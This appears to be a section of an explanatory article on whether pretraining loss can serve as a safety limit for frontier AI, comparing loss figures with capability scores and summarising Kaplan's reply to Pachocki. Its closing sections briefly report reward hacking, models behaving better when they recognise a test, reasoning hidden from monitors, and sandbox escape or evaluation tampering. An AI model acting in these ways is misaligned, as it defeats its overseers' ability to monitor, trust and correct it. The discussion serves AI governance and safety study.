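
### Comparing developers

Differences between tokenizers make the first weakness worse. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that assigned the code the same total probability as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. Without a correction, GPT-4o's figure could understate its progress.

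Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly when they cooperate. It tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own evaluation set, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case and suggested using bits per byte and new shared test sets for wider comparisons.

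Reporting loss in bits per byte would remove most of the distortion from different tokenizers, but companies that train on different data could still report equal losses for models with different abilities. Comparisons over time within one company are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between companies, provided the data mixture does not change much.

A more basic objection is that average loss can hide the errors that make an answer wrong. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low score does not prove accuracy. Suppose a model writes out a 100-token calculation and gives 99 of the correct tokens a probability of 99% each. It gives the remaining correct token, a crucial digit, only 10%, and gives a wrong digit a higher probability. The average loss is 0.03, but the answer is wrong. Long tasks contain many such crucial tokens, and the average does not show whether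 the remaining loss is in the wording or in the decisive steps.

### Ability without lower loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit.

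Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the loss barely changed, but the score rose by 22 points. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic had measured for its own leading models earlier in the year. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

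GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored lower than o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The gap between loss and ability is just as clear over a longer period. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for the flat stretch is that OpenAI had largely stopped scaling up pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift over the same period to reinforcement learning on existing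 base models, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

So the loss curve may describe pretraining accurately but still be a poor measure of what the models could do. In late 2025, anyone who judged progress by loss alone would have concluded that little had happened since GPT-4.

Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training elicits them. On this view, o3's skill was already latent in a base model with a loss of about 0.90, and the same methods would have produced something stronger from a better base model. This is plausible, and it explains why GPT-4.5's score is a poor measure of what its base model could have become. But loss is still a poor measure of present capability, because the same base model can score 127 or 149 depending on later training. Pachocki's view also implies that a developer whose model reaches a given loss cannot know how much more ability future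 methods will draw out.

According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The same is true of the Direct Approach, in which a low enough loss would guarantee that a model can do what human authors do, but a high loss does not show that it can't. A safety limit needs the opposite guarantee, that a model below the limit lacks dangerous abilities.

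### The unknown floor

Even within pretraining, equal reductions in loss do not mean equal progress. Suppose OpenAI reduces the loss on its code from 0.76 to 0.69. With the same algorithms and the compute exponent of 0.15 used above, the compute this takes depends on the lowest possible loss. If that is 0.50, the removable part falls from 0.26 to 0.19, which takes about 8 times as much compute. If it is 0.65, the removable part falls from 0.11 to 0.04, which takes about 850 times as much.

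Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. That may be right, since models learn the easiest regularities in text first. But the floor depends on the text and nobody can measure it directly, so developers have no principled way to space a series of limits on loss. A 0.05 drop in loss might be a modest advance at one point on the scale and a very large one at the next.

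A slowing loss curve would be ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that progress has slowed, or that only the hardest and most valuable reductions in loss remain.

### How a limit could change behaviour

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Under a limit based on loss, developers would have a reason to make their loss look high, the reverse of the incentive on a leaderboard. A developer could, for example, leave much of its code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. The measured loss on code would stay high, but the final model might program just as well. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between training phases, which would make this difficult to police.

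A more serious concern is that developers would comply with the limit honestly, by pretraining smaller models and doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this could be less safe, because an agent trained with flawed rewards can learn to chase high scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's measurements offer some support. Scores from its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The four models all come from one company and probably differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. A model that recognises a test may behave better only during it.

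In the same reply, Kaplan concedes to Pachocki that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. According to IT之家, Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Both points support the worry that lower loss makes oversight harder. Kaplan responds that developers can also strengthen the monitoring models, which could still catch specific acts such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

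Kaplan proposes replacing a single loss threshold with measuring capability scores after post-training, testing directly whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. The capability score would have flagged o3, which a loss limit would have missed, but it would only be available after the developer had trained the model.
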